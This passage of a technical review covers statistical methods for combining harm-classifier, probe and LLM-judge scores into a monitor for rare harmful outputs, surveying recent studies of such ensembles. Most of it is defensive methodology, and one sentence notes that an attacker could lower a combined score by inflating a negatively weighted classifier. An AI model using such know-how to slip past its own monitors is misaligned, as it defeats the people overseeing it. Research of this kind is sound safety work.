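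Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, prove a slightly broader result. If one group's covariance matrix is a multiple of the other's, a single set of weights gives the highest sensitivity of any weighted sum at every false-positive rate. But Meisner and colleagues point out that the two matrices must be equal for this weighted sum to outperform all curved rules as well. In the previous section's disc example, the matrices were proportional but unequal, so the plain sum was the best weighted sum, but the disc still performed better.

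If the scores in each class are normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and any covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, Su and Liu's weights (Σ₁ + Σ₀)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) maximise the area under the ROC curve. Other weights may do better at a particular false-alarm limit.

### Logistic regression as a combiner

In practice the operator rarely computes these matrices. Logistic regression assumes that

log-odds of harm = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

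and chooses the intercept b and the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The bell curves with equal covariance satisfy this assumption exactly, but so do many other distributions. In the running example, with as many harmful as harmless labels, the ideal fit has weights of 2.12 for both classifiers and an intercept of −4.5.

The labelled set doesn't need to have the same base rate as real traffic. Pepe, Cai and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve*, note that researchers can select cases by their outcome and still estimate every coefficient except the intercept. An operator can label 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs and use the resulting weights on traffic in which 1 output in 10,000 is harmful. To turn the score into a probability for that traffic, the operator subtracts ln(9,999), or about 9.2, from the intercept.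 This doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so the ROC curve stays the same.

Logistic regression can perform poorly when its assumption fails. Pepe and colleagues combined 957 protein measurements two at a time, using data from 167 men with prostate cancer and 81 without. For most pairs, logistic regression did about as well as weights that maximise the area under the ROC curve (the AUC). For some it did much worse, and a few of its combinations were worse than one of the two proteins alone. Some poor results are unsurprising among more than 450,000 possible pairs, but they show that a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a better ROC curve.

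Choosing weights to maximise the AUC seems to work about as well as logistic regression when the logistic model is correct. Pepe and colleagues ran 500 simulations, each with 50 cases and 50 controls whose scores were normally distributed. Both methods reached an average AUC of 0.838, compared with a best possible value of 0.841 in that setting.

Meisner and colleagues compared logistic regression, a robust version of it that limits the influence of any single case, and their own method, which maximises sensitivity while capping the false-positive rate. In their simulations, the log-odds depended on the cube of the difference between two markers, so no weighted sum was exactly right. The table shows average sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 5%, after training on 800 cases.

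| Link between log-odds and disease | Outliers | Logistic regression | Robust logistic regression | Direct maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | None | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Logistic | 5% of cases | 11.8% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Piecewise logistic | None | 38.9% | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| Piecewise logistic | 5% of cases | 17.9% | 29.4% | 30.8% |

Without outliers, the extra work of optimizing for the limit directly brings no improvement. With outliers, ordinary logistic regression does badly because the cubed term dominates at extreme marker values and reverses the pattern in the rest of the data. Most of the improvement comes from switching to robust logistic regression, which any operator can do with standard software.

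### Why scores should be on the log-odds scale

If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratios of the scores multiply, so their logarithms add. Guards and probes usually report probabilities rather than likelihood ratios, but for a well-calibrated score s, the log-odds log(s/(1 − s)) equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio plus a constant. The operator should therefore convert each score to log-odds before fitting the weights.

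Adding two classifiers' probabilities can rank outputs in a different order from their odds of harm. Suppose both classifiers are calibrated for a set in which half the outputs are harmful. One output scores 0.99 and 0.30, and another scores 0.80 and 0.80. The sums are 1.29 and 1.60, which ranks the second output higher. But the odds of harm are 99 × 0.43, or about 42 to 1, for the first output and 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, for the second. Raising a score from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the sum but makes the odds about ten times as high.

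The loss can be fairly small. If the operator in the running example converted both scores to probabilities this way and added them, the sum would catch about 41% of harmful outputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 46% for the sum of log-odds.

Logistic regression on log-odds also corrects simple kinds of miscalibration. If one guard's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be, the fit halves that guard's weight. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the operator can cap them, for example at 0.0001 and 0.9999. If a guard computes its score by comparing the logits for "yes" and "no", the operator can avoid the cap by calculating the log-odds directly as y − n, before any rounding.

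The same sum can include classifiers that return only a label. The two yes/no guards from the Youden section each flag 80% of harmful and 10% of harmless outputs, so a flag adds ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 and a pass adds ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50. Two flags add up to 4.16, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 64 found earlier.

Heng and Soh use a cruder method for image classifiers, choosing the weight so that neither of the two scores dominates the sum. This may be good enough when very few labels are available.

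### Maximising J directly

Logistic regression does not directly maximize the Youden index (J), and several researchers have preferred to choose weights that do. *Optimal Linear Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Biomarkers Based on Youden Index* (2014) argues that weights chosen for the AUC may be suboptimal at the threshold doctors use.

The obvious method is a grid search. The operator fixes one weight at 1, tries many values for the others, and computes the best J for each combination. With 201 values per weight, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, two classifiers require 201 combinations and five require 201⁴, or about 1.6 billion.

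A stepwise search takes much less computation. *A Stepwise Algorithm for Linearly Combining Biomarkers under Youden Index Maximization* finds the pair of markers with the highest J, treats their weighted sum as a single marker, and then adds whichever remaining marker raises J the most, until all are included. For five classifiers on the same grid, a basic version tries about 3,200 combinations. It never revisits an earlier weight, so it can miss the best sum. Computation is still heavy above four variables, according to the manual for *SLModels*, Aznar-Gimeno, Esteban and colleagues' software package for this method.

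The min-max method avoids the search by keeping only the highest and lowest scores. Liu, Liu and Halabi (2011), in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, use

highest score + λ × lowest score,

so there is a single number λ to choose, however many classifiers there are. They chose λ for the AUC, and others later adapted the method to J. With two classifiers and λ = 1 this is just the plain sum. With five, it throws away the middle three scores and ignores which classifier gave which score.

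In Liu and colleagues' simulation with five markers and equal covariances, the min-max method had an AUC of 0.859 and the best weighted sum had 0.938. When they gave the groups different covariances, the methods performed nearly equally, with weighted sums at about 0.84. When they exponentiated those same scores, the best weighted sum fell to 0.762 and Su and Liu's weights fell to 0.633, while the min-max method had 0.847. An operator could reverse this drop by taking logarithms before adding, so the result supports choosing the right scale as much as it supports the min-max method. The exact figures are doubtful, because no rule could have an AUC above 0.78 with the means and correlations that Liu and colleagues print for the equal-covariance case.

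Another approach is to smooth J. The jumps that make counted errors hard to optimise also make the estimated weights less stable. *Optimal Linear Combination of Biomarkers by Weighted Youden Index Maximization* (2025) keeps the jumps and obtains cube root asymptotics, so halving the error in the weights takes about eight times as many labels instead of the usual four. Sun and colleagues replace each jump with a normal curve of width h. If h is 0.1, an output 0.05 above the threshold counts as 0.69 of a flag. They also add a penalty that sets the weights of useless markers to exactly 0. A smoothed J can still have several peaks, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

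Sun, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard*, first choose the weights by maximising a smooth approximation to the AUC. They then hold the weights fixed, so the threshold that maximises J is the only number left to find. The AUC uses every pair of a harmful and a harmless output, so it changes less abruptly than J, which depends on the few outputs near the threshold. The paper also extends the method to labels that may be wrong.

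If the probability of harm rises with some weighted sum of the scores, this shortcut loses nothing with enough data, because the same weights maximise the AUC, J and the sensitivity at every false-alarm limit. If it doesn't, weights chosen for J can do better at the Youden threshold. An operator with a strict false-alarm limit has little reason to use those weights, since they are tuned to a different threshold. The two-stage method suits such an operator better, because the operator can apply the limit instead of J in the second stage without changing the weights.

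### Training J and test J

Searching for the highest J on a set of labels will overstate how well the rule works on new outputs. Suppose a classifier's scores are pure noise, so its true J is 0. On 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs, the best threshold will have an average J of 0.12. With 500 of each, the average is still 0.04. These figures come from choosing the threshold alone, and searching over weights as well widens the gap.

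The same problem affects limits on false alarms. In Meisner and colleagues' simulations with 200 training cases and a 5% limit, thresholds from logistic regression produced false-positive rates of 5.5% to 5.9% on new data. Their direct method, which estimates the weights and threshold together, produced rates of 6.8% to 7.3%. On real data about diabetes, they set a limit of 10% using 332 women and tested the rules on another 200. The false-positive rate was 18.2% for logistic regression and 25.8% for the direct method. Such large overshoots suggest that the healthy women in the two sets differed, but the more closely fitted rule still exceeded the limit by more. Operators should choose the threshold, and report J, on labelled outputs not used to fit the weights.

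### How much correlated errors matter

In the running example, adding a second classifier helps a lot because the two make independent errors. If their scores instead had a correlation of ρ within both the harmful and the harmless outputs, the sum would separate the two groups by 2.12 × √(2/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations.

| Classifiers | Correlation of errors | Separation | J | Caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
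|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 2.12 | 0.71 | 17% |
| Two | 0.8 | 2.24 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Two | 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.78 | 26% |
| Two | 0.2 | 2.74 | 0.83 | 36% |
| Two | 0 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 46% |

The second classifier is hardly worth running if its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's. When the errors are independent, Youden's J rises by only about a fifth, so J, like AUROC, understates the gain at the strict limit.

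Adding more classifiers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Ten classifiers with a correlation of 0.8 catch only 23% at the strict limit. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of classifiers only approaches the separation of 3.00 that two independent ones achieve.

The operator should measure the correlation separately among harmful and harmless outputs. In this example, two classifiers with independent errors would have an overall correlation of 0.53 in a labelled set that is half harmful, only because both give harmful outputs higher scores.

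Heng and Soh found some evidence that combining scores of different designs helps. They studied image recognition, using a score to decide which images a classifier should decline to label, and measured the average error rate on the rest across all possible thresholds. The best single score, based on the classifier's outputs, had an error rate of 5.67%. Adding a second score of the same kind reduced it only to 5.61%. Adding a score based on distances to training images reduced it to 5.01%, although the distance score alone was slightly worse than the best single score. For harm monitoring, this favours pairing a probe with a judge over running two guards trained on similar data.

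A weak second classifier may not help much, even if it is independent of the first. *Optimising classification of Parkinson’s disease* combined a smell test with a questionnaire about sleep, using 835 patients and 887 healthy people. The tests' likelihood ratios were almost uncorrelated, so the researchers multiplied them. At a sensitivity of 80%, the false-positive rate fell from 3.6% to 3.0%, but at 90% it rose slightly, from 6.4% to 6.7%. The smell test was already so good that the questionnaire added little.

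### Non-negative weights

The formula can give a classifier a negative weight. Suppose the second classifier in the running example separates the groups by only 1 standard deviation and has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The best weights are proportional to 1.32 and −0.70, so a higher score from the second classifier makes an output less likely to be flagged. The second score mostly reflects errors that both classifiers share, such as a reaction to alarming vocabulary, and subtracting a multiple of it removes some of those errors from the sum. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this sum catches 25% of harmful outputs, compared with 17% for the first classifier alone.

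Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, argues against allowing negative weights. The system screens orders for synthetic DNA using three scores for how hazardous the ordered protein is: its sequence similarity to known toxins, the average judgement of a panel of language models, and the similarity of its written description to those of known toxins. Hasan combines the scores by logistic regression and requires every weight to be at least 0, so that an increase in any score never lowers the combined score. If the fit produces negative weights, Hasan drops the score with the most negative one and refits until no weight is negative.

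The example above supports this caution. If the correlation between the two classifiers fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in use, the sum with the negative weight would catch only 9% of harmful outputs at the same false-positive rate, about half as many as the first classifier alone. An attacker could also exploit the negative weight by raising an output's score on the second classifier, which would lower the sum. The disc rule has a similar weakness. Avoiding negative weights gives up a possible gain but makes the rule harder to break.

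Hasan uses conformal risk control to set the threshold, with a 5% limit on misses instead of false alarms. With 51 to 58 hazards in the calibration set, that limit allows one miss.

Hasan tested the system ten times, each time on a family of organisms whose toxins were absent from the training and calibration data. It missed none of the 138 toxins in total and wrongly flagged one of 276 harmless proteins. Results for individual signals and combinations, averaged over the ten families, were:

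| Signals | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity | 0% | 100% |
| Description similarity | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Language-model panel | 0% | 1.75% |
| Panel and description similarity | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

Sequence similarity provides almost no information about an unfamiliar family, so the threshold had to drop until everything was flagged. Adding this score to the other two made the result slightly worse, because a non-negative weight limits the harm from a useless score but doesn't eliminate it. The formal guarantee was much weaker than the actual results because the test families differed from the calibration data. It allowed expected miss rates of 24% to 49%.

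The near-perfect scores may also overstate how well the method works. Hasan defines a toxin by a keyword in a protein database, and the panel is given a description that includes the protein's keywords. Unless Hasan removed that keyword, the panel could get the label directly from the description. Hasan also does not compare the constrained weights with unconstrained ones, so the results show that a non-negative sum can work well but not that the constraint improved it.

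### Adding product terms

Defenders of kernels object that a weighted sum misses interactions. One classifier might detect dangerous topics and another detailed instructions, and an output might be harmful only when it contains both. A weighted sum could flag an encyclopedia article on nerve agents because its topic score is very high.

The cheap remedy is to add a few new columns to the regression. Pepe and colleagues point out that the inputs to a weighted sum may themselves be transformations or products of the original scores. With two classifiers, the operator can fit

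b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂ + w₄x₁² + w₅x₂².

When the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow multivariate normal distributions with different covariances, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the scores, their squares and their pairwise products, plus a constant, so no kernel method can outperform a rule of this form. The disc rule, for instance, needs only the scores and their squares. Adding all the squares and products requires three extra weights for two classifiers and fifteen for five, so the operator may prefer to add only the products that have a plausible explanation.

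Adding squared and product terms can make a large difference. In another of Meisner and colleagues' simulations, the two markers were tightly correlated among sick people but unrelated and widely scattered among healthy people. At a false-positive rate of 10%, weighted sums from logistic regression and from their direct method each caught 32% of the sick people. Given the distributions they report, the best rule with these terms would catch about 90%. Harm scores are unlikely to show such a pattern. That rule flags a narrow band of middling values and passes many people with higher ones, whereas a higher harm score should mean that harm is more likely.

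Products can also break the principle that higher scores should never make an output look safer. On the log-odds scale, scores of −4 and −4 have a product of 16, the same as 4 and 4, so a positive weight on the product raises the combined score of outputs that both classifiers consider very safe. An operator can avoid this by multiplying only the amounts by which the scores exceed some cutoff a:

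max(x₁ − a, 0) × max(x₂ − a, 0).

This term is 0 unless both scores are above the cutoff, and then it grows as either score rises, so the rule stays monotone if the term's weight is non-negative. The term adds only one weight, and the operator can check on separate labelled outputs whether including it catches more harm at the chosen false-alarm limit.

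## Whether nonlinear combination helps on language-model classifiers

So far, the evidence for curved rules has come mainly from simulations, and the evidence for weighted sums from mathematics and medical tests. Seven recent studies instead combine scores that language models or their monitors produced. None uses a kernel, but four compare a simple rule with a more flexible one on the same scores.

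### A weighted sum in production

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had three classifiers: a linear probe, a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a guard about a third of that size. They combined them in pairs by averaging their logits:

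z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂.

These logits are log-odds of harm, so the rule is a weighted sum on the scale that the previous section recommends.

For each pair, they set the threshold on the combined score to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They then measured how many harmful responses got through in about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain them. In effect, this measures sensitivity under a strict false-alarm limit. The probe and the larger guard together missed the fewest harmful responses, substantially fewer than either alone. Pairing the two guards brought only a modest improvement.

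The researchers chose α for each pair on the same exchanges they used to report results, which makes the results look better than they should. The bias is probably small for the best pair, because equal weights worked almost as well as the chosen ones. The final system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the guard 0.45. A logit that varies more has more influence at the same weight, so these weights don't mean that the two classifiers matter about equally.

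The researchers ran the final system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-positive rate was at most 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues did not try a nonlinear function of the two logits, so their results can't show whether one would have done better. There was little left to gain on these exchanges, though, because the probe alone let through about 100 of the 7,000 (1.4%), and the pair let through fewer.

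The production system does have one nonlinear step. It runs the guard only when the probe's score passes a threshold, which saves money. In the researchers' tests, a two-stage system of this kind missed less than the guard alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

### Four rules for detecting hallucinations

The largest comparison of combining rules is in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). The positive class is hallucination (wrong answers, false claims or faulty code) rather than harm, but the task has the same form, because a rule has to merge 8 to 19 scores for each answer or claim into one.

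Some scores come from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Others measure how well the answer agrees with ten more answers to the same question, and a few come from asking the model whether its answer is right. The researchers took answers from four language models on eight tests, which gives 32 settings. The share of hallucinations ranged from 6% to 92%.

They compared two linear rules and two nonlinear ones. The linear rules are a weighted average, whose weights must be between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and logistic regression, which can use any weights. The nonlinear rules are random forests and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds classification trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They trained every rule on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest, over 25 random splits. The table shows the AUROC for some of the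 32 settings, along with averages over all 32 that were calculated from the published figures.

| Test and model | Best single score | Weighted average | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OpenR1-Math), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics (OpenR1-Math), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
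| Reading comprehension (DROP), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Factual questions (HotpotQA), GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench), GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 32 settings | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.794 | 0.781 |

The best of the four rules beat the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they used the test results to pick the best single score, which an operator could not do. However, they picked the best rule in the same way. Logistic regression alone, without any choice between rules, beat the best single score in 25 settings, tied in 5 and lost in 2.

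Combining the scores with logistic regression raised the average AUROC by 0.017 over the best single score. A random forest raised the average by another 0.006, but gradient boosting averaged 0.007 lower than logistic regression. The random forest did better than logistic regression in 13 settings, worse in 7 and the same in 12. On the programming test, the random forest and both weighted sums performed equally well for all four language models.

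On the mathematics test, which seems to give the strongest support for a nonlinear rule, logistic regression matched the random forest for one of the two Gemini models. The random forest reached 0.90 for both. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weighted average reached 0.86, but logistic regression, which is also a weighted sum but with free weights, reached 0.90. For the other model, the weighted average reached 0.80 and logistic regression 0.85.

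For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average had an AUROC of 0.80, lower than that of one of the scores it combined. The model's stated probability that its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.86 by itself. A weighted average could have matched that by putting all its weight on this score, so the 0.80 reflects a poor search for weights rather than a limit of linear rules. The random forest's advantage over the best weighted average is therefore at most 0.04.

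Some of that advantage may also come from the scale of the scores. The researchers gave all four rules the raw scores, without converting them to log-odds. This can make a weighted sum perform worse, but it doesn't affect a tree, which only compares each score with a threshold. One of the scores is the product of the probabilities of every token in the answer, so it is close to 0 for almost any long answer. Taking its logarithm would spread those answers out again.

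The reading test is a better example of a real nonlinear gain. The random forest beat logistic regression by 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.03 for GPT-4o mini and by 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two tied for GPT-4o. The researchers don't examine what produced these gains.

Simpler rules needed fewer labels. The weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and logistic regression after 200 to 300, although logistic regression kept improving up to 400 or 500 on the mathematics test. The tree-based rules needed 300 to 500. On one set of long answers about rivers, gradient boosting got slightly worse as the training data grew, which suggests overfitting.

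The researchers also trained rules on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, such as a different set of mathematics problems. The best transferred rule beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in 2 and lost in 3. It was never more than 0.03 below the best rule trained on the target dataset. They did not test transfer between kinds of task or between language models. They recommend logistic regression as the best compromise, and their figures support this for anyone with a few hundred labels.

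### Interactions between scores

Neural networks can represent interactions that a weighted sum misses, so comparing these networks with simpler rules can show whether the interactions matter.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ratings from ten judges, each of which rated answers on one quality such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. They used these ratings to predict a preference score from a language model playing one of 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in the preference score that a combining rule explains.

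| Rule | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Straight line fitted to one number (the average or the best judge) | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The additive model fits a separate curve to each judge's score and adds the results, so the effect of one judge can't depend on another. The neural network can fit both curves and interactions between judges, but it gained only 0.003, so interactions hardly mattered. How much the curves mattered is unclear, because Sprejer and colleagues did not report a sum of all ten judges' scores with fitted weights. The increase from 0.544 to 0.575 could come from the curves, from unequal weights or from both.

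These preferences also provide little evidence about harm. The harmlessness judge was among the three judges that contributed least to the prediction, so an interaction that matters for harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, directly compared a weighted sum with a neural network for combining forecasts. He asked 15 language models for the probability that statements about future events would come true, then trained both rules on 160 statements and tested them on 94 later ones, of which 44 came true. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better.

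| Rule | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |

Douven concludes that a linear combination captures most of the benefit. The results are consistent with that, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate gain from nonlinear combination. With 94 statements, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, more than twice the difference between the two rules.

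The forecasts were also weak. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The neural network did worse than that, and logistic regression did only slightly better. Much of the improvement over the plain average probably came from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%, which doesn't require a complex way of combining them.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only one combining rule, a stacked neural network, in *LLM Safety From Within*. Their harm classifier, SIREN, reads activations from every layer of a language model. They built four versions on models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, then trained a small neural network on separate data to combine the versions' logits. Across seven public safety benchmarks, the best single version had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) of 86.7, and the best combination had 87.7.

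That one-point gain comes from the best of 11 combinations. Six of the 11 scored below their best member. All six included the version built on Llama-3.1-8B, even though it was the second best of the four classifiers when used alone, with 86.3. The four combinations without it all beat their best member.

A good combining rule should ignore a member that doesn't help, but the neural network evidently did not learn to do this. It may have overfitted, or this version's logits may have behaved differently on the validation data than on the test data. Jiao and colleagues did not try a weighted sum, so it is unclear whether a simpler rule would have avoided the problem.

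### Weights that change from text to text

Another kind of nonlinear rule keeps the weighted sum but sets new weights for each text. This could help if, for example, one judge is reliable on code and another on dialogue. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small language models that graded summaries, dialogues, translations and other texts.

Each judge gives a probability to every possible grade. A small network reads these probabilities and assigns the judges weights for that particular text. The system then takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the probabilities and computes an expected grade from the result. The researchers measured the Spearman correlation with human grades, which compares how two sets of grades rank the same texts. Averaged over ten combinations of dataset and grading scale, the results were:

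| Method | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.304 |
| Fixed weights that allow for correlated errors | 0.341 |
| Best single judge in each case | 0.341 |
| Weights chosen for each text | 0.383 |

About half of the gain over equal weights came from better fixed weights. The remaining 0.043 came from choosing weights for each text and was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.085). When the researchers added six more combinations, the average advantage over fixed weights shrank to 0.025, which was also not significant. Choosing weights for each text may help a little, but this study doesn't establish that it does.

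Liu and colleagues also found a case where a flexible rule did worse than equal weights. For translations, they added COMET, an established automatic metric, to a pool of three judges. COMET alone had a correlation of 0.433 with the human grades, and equal weights for all four preserved most of that, at 0.393. With weights chosen for each text, the correlation fell to 0.162, below the 0.247 that the same method had reached without COMET. They suggest that COMET's scores were distributed too differently from those of the judges. Adding a probe to a set of prompted judges could cause the same problem, which an operator can detect by checking on separate labels whether the combination still beats its best member.

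### Different classifiers or more of the same

Several of these studies also show that the benefit of combining scores depends heavily on which scores are used. Chauhan and colleagues repeated their comparison on the 20 short-answer settings with restricted sets of scores. When they used only the six scores based on word probabilities, the best rule beat the best single score in 11 settings. When they used only the scores that can be computed without these probabilities, most of which compare repeated answers in different ways, the best rule beat the best single score in 19. The six probability scores all summarise the same list of numbers, so each adds little to the others.

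Cunningham and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their probe's success. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger guard's scores than the smaller guard's scores did, although all three classifiers were trained on the same kind of data. They measured this on the testers' exchanges, so the correlations don't show how much the classifiers' false alarms overlap on ordinary traffic. Their main result is better evidence, because they measured missed harm with refusals held at 0.1%.

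Liu and colleagues' judges were much more alike. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.78, close to the level at which a second classifier in the running example is hardly worth adding. Among the best three judges, the correlation was 0.71. No choice of weights can recover information missing from all the judges' scores, so it is unsurprising that combining six of them with good fixed weights did no better on average than using the best one alone.

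In Douven's logistic regression, the size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with the accuracy of its forecasts. He takes this to mean that the regression exploits differences between the models and does not simply pick the best ones. He may well be right, but with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Nine of the 15 weights were also negative, and negative weights can fail badly when the correlations between models change.

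*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of diversity among judges, using responses from five monitored models. It compared all 20 groups of three different judges from a pool of six small language models with a group of three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Each judge voted on whether a response was harmful, and two votes were enough to flag it. This is a linear combination, since it adds up the votes and applies a threshold of 2. A much larger language model supplied the correct labels, according to which between about 1% and 8% of the responses were harmful.

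The table gives the median precision of the 20 mixed committees and the precision of the identical committee. J is calculated from the published sensitivities and false-positive rates. For the mixed committees, the sensitivity and false-positive rate are separate medians, so the J values are approximate.

| Monitored model | Precision, mixed | Precision, identical | J, mixed | J, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
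| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5% | 43.6% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% | 23.6% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| phi-4 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% | 32.8% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 34.0% | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the two GLM models, where the mixed committees had higher precision and fewer false alarms. But the identical committee had the higher J on both GLM models, while the mixed committees had the higher J on the two Qwen models. The measures rank the committees differently because the committees were not equally strict. The mixed committees flagged fewer items, both harmful and harmless, on the GLM models and more of both on the Qwen models.

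An operator can use the cost rule to choose a committee in such cases. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the identical committee is better for GLM-4-9B-Chat and the typical mixed one is better for Qwen3.5-9B. In both cases, the other committee is better if a miss is less than about four times as bad. To show whether diversity helps in general, the researchers would have had to compare the committees at the same false-positive rate. They would also have had to test identical committees of each of the other five judges, since any difference here could be due to the quality of Llama-3.1-8B.

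The classifiers' model families are not a reliable guide to diversity either. Jiao and colleagues report that combinations across the Qwen and Llama families tended to do better than combinations within one family. Among their six pairs, though, the two within a family averaged 86.4 and the four mixed pairs averaged 86.1. Measuring the correlation between the classifiers' errors is safer than inferring it from their model families.

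### Rare harm and strict limits

The studies differ in what they combined, how common the positive class was and how they measured success, which limits what they can show about a monitor for rare harmful outputs.

| Study | Scores combined | Positive class | Measure | Weighted sum or fixed weights | More flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Logits of a probe and a guard | Harmful responses, share not given | Harm missed at 0.1% refusals | Better than either alone | Not tried |
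| Chauhan and colleagues | 8 to 19 uncertainty scores | Hallucinations, 6% to 92% | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.794 (random forest), 0.781 (boosting) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Logits of two to four harm classifiers | Harmful texts, share not given | Macro F1 | Not tried | 87.7, against 86.7 for the best single classifier |
| Douven | 15 forecasts | Events that happened, 47% | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.264 |
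| Sprejer and colleagues | Scores of ten judges | None (preference scores) | R² | 0.498 (plain average) | 0.575 (additive), 0.578 (neural network) |
| Chen and colleagues | Votes of three judges | Harmful responses, 1% to 8% | Precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate | Better or worse than identical judges, depending on the model | Not tried |
| Liu and colleagues | Grades from six judges | None (human grades) | Spearman correlation | 0.341 | 0.383 |

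Three of the seven studies are about detecting harm, but none of them compares a linear rule with a nonlinear one. The other four make some comparison of this kind, but for hallucinations, forecasts and the quality of answers. None of the seven trains a kernel rule or chooses a combining rule by maximising J, so none directly tests the method that Xu and colleagues propose, either at the Youden threshold or under a strict false-alarm limit.

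The indirect evidence favours starting with a weighted sum. When researchers fitted a weighted sum properly, more flexible rules usually gained little, and some did worse. Harm classifiers should also need nonlinear rules less than hallucination scores do, because developers train them so that a higher score means more harm. Hallucination scores can be based on word probabilities, which developers don't train to rise steadily with the chance that the whole answer is right.

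However, most of these measures would not reveal a gain confined to the strictest thresholds. If the combined scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the running example, raising AUROC from 0.850 to 0.856 would raise sensitivity at a 0.1% false-positive rate only from 5.2% to 5.6%. But a curved rule can change the ROC curve unevenly, so it could catch much more or much less harm at that rate while barely changing AUROC.

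Tree-based rules in particular may help less. A tree gives the same score to every output beyond its last dividing value, so a random forest can't rank the most extreme outputs by how extreme they are, as a weighted sum can. This matters under a strict limit, because the threshold then lies among those outputs. A Gaussian kernel has a related weakness, since its value falls to almost zero far from the labelled outputs.

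Cunningham and colleagues could test this with a small extension of their experiment. They already have two logits for each of the testers' exchanges and each WildChat conversation. They could fit a weighted sum and a kernel rule on some of each, set both thresholds to refuse 0.1% of other WildChat conversations, and count the harmful responses that each rule misses in the remaining exchanges. Splitting the exchanges by tester would keep one person's methods from appearing in both the training and the test data. With only two inputs, they could also plot both boundaries and see where the rules disagree.

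## How many labelled unsafe outputs the estimates need

Any such comparison requires labels, and labels take time because a person has to read each output and judge it. If only 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, nearly all of that reading turns up harmless text. The operator has four things to estimate: the weights in the combined score, the threshold, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. They differ greatly in how many labelled positives they require, a labelled positive being an output that someone has checked and judged harmful. These are rough figures for the running example:

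| Estimate | Labelled positives | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | None | Many, unlabelled |
| Threshold for a false-alarm limit | None | Many, unlabelled |
| Weights for two scores | Tens | Many, mostly unlabelled |
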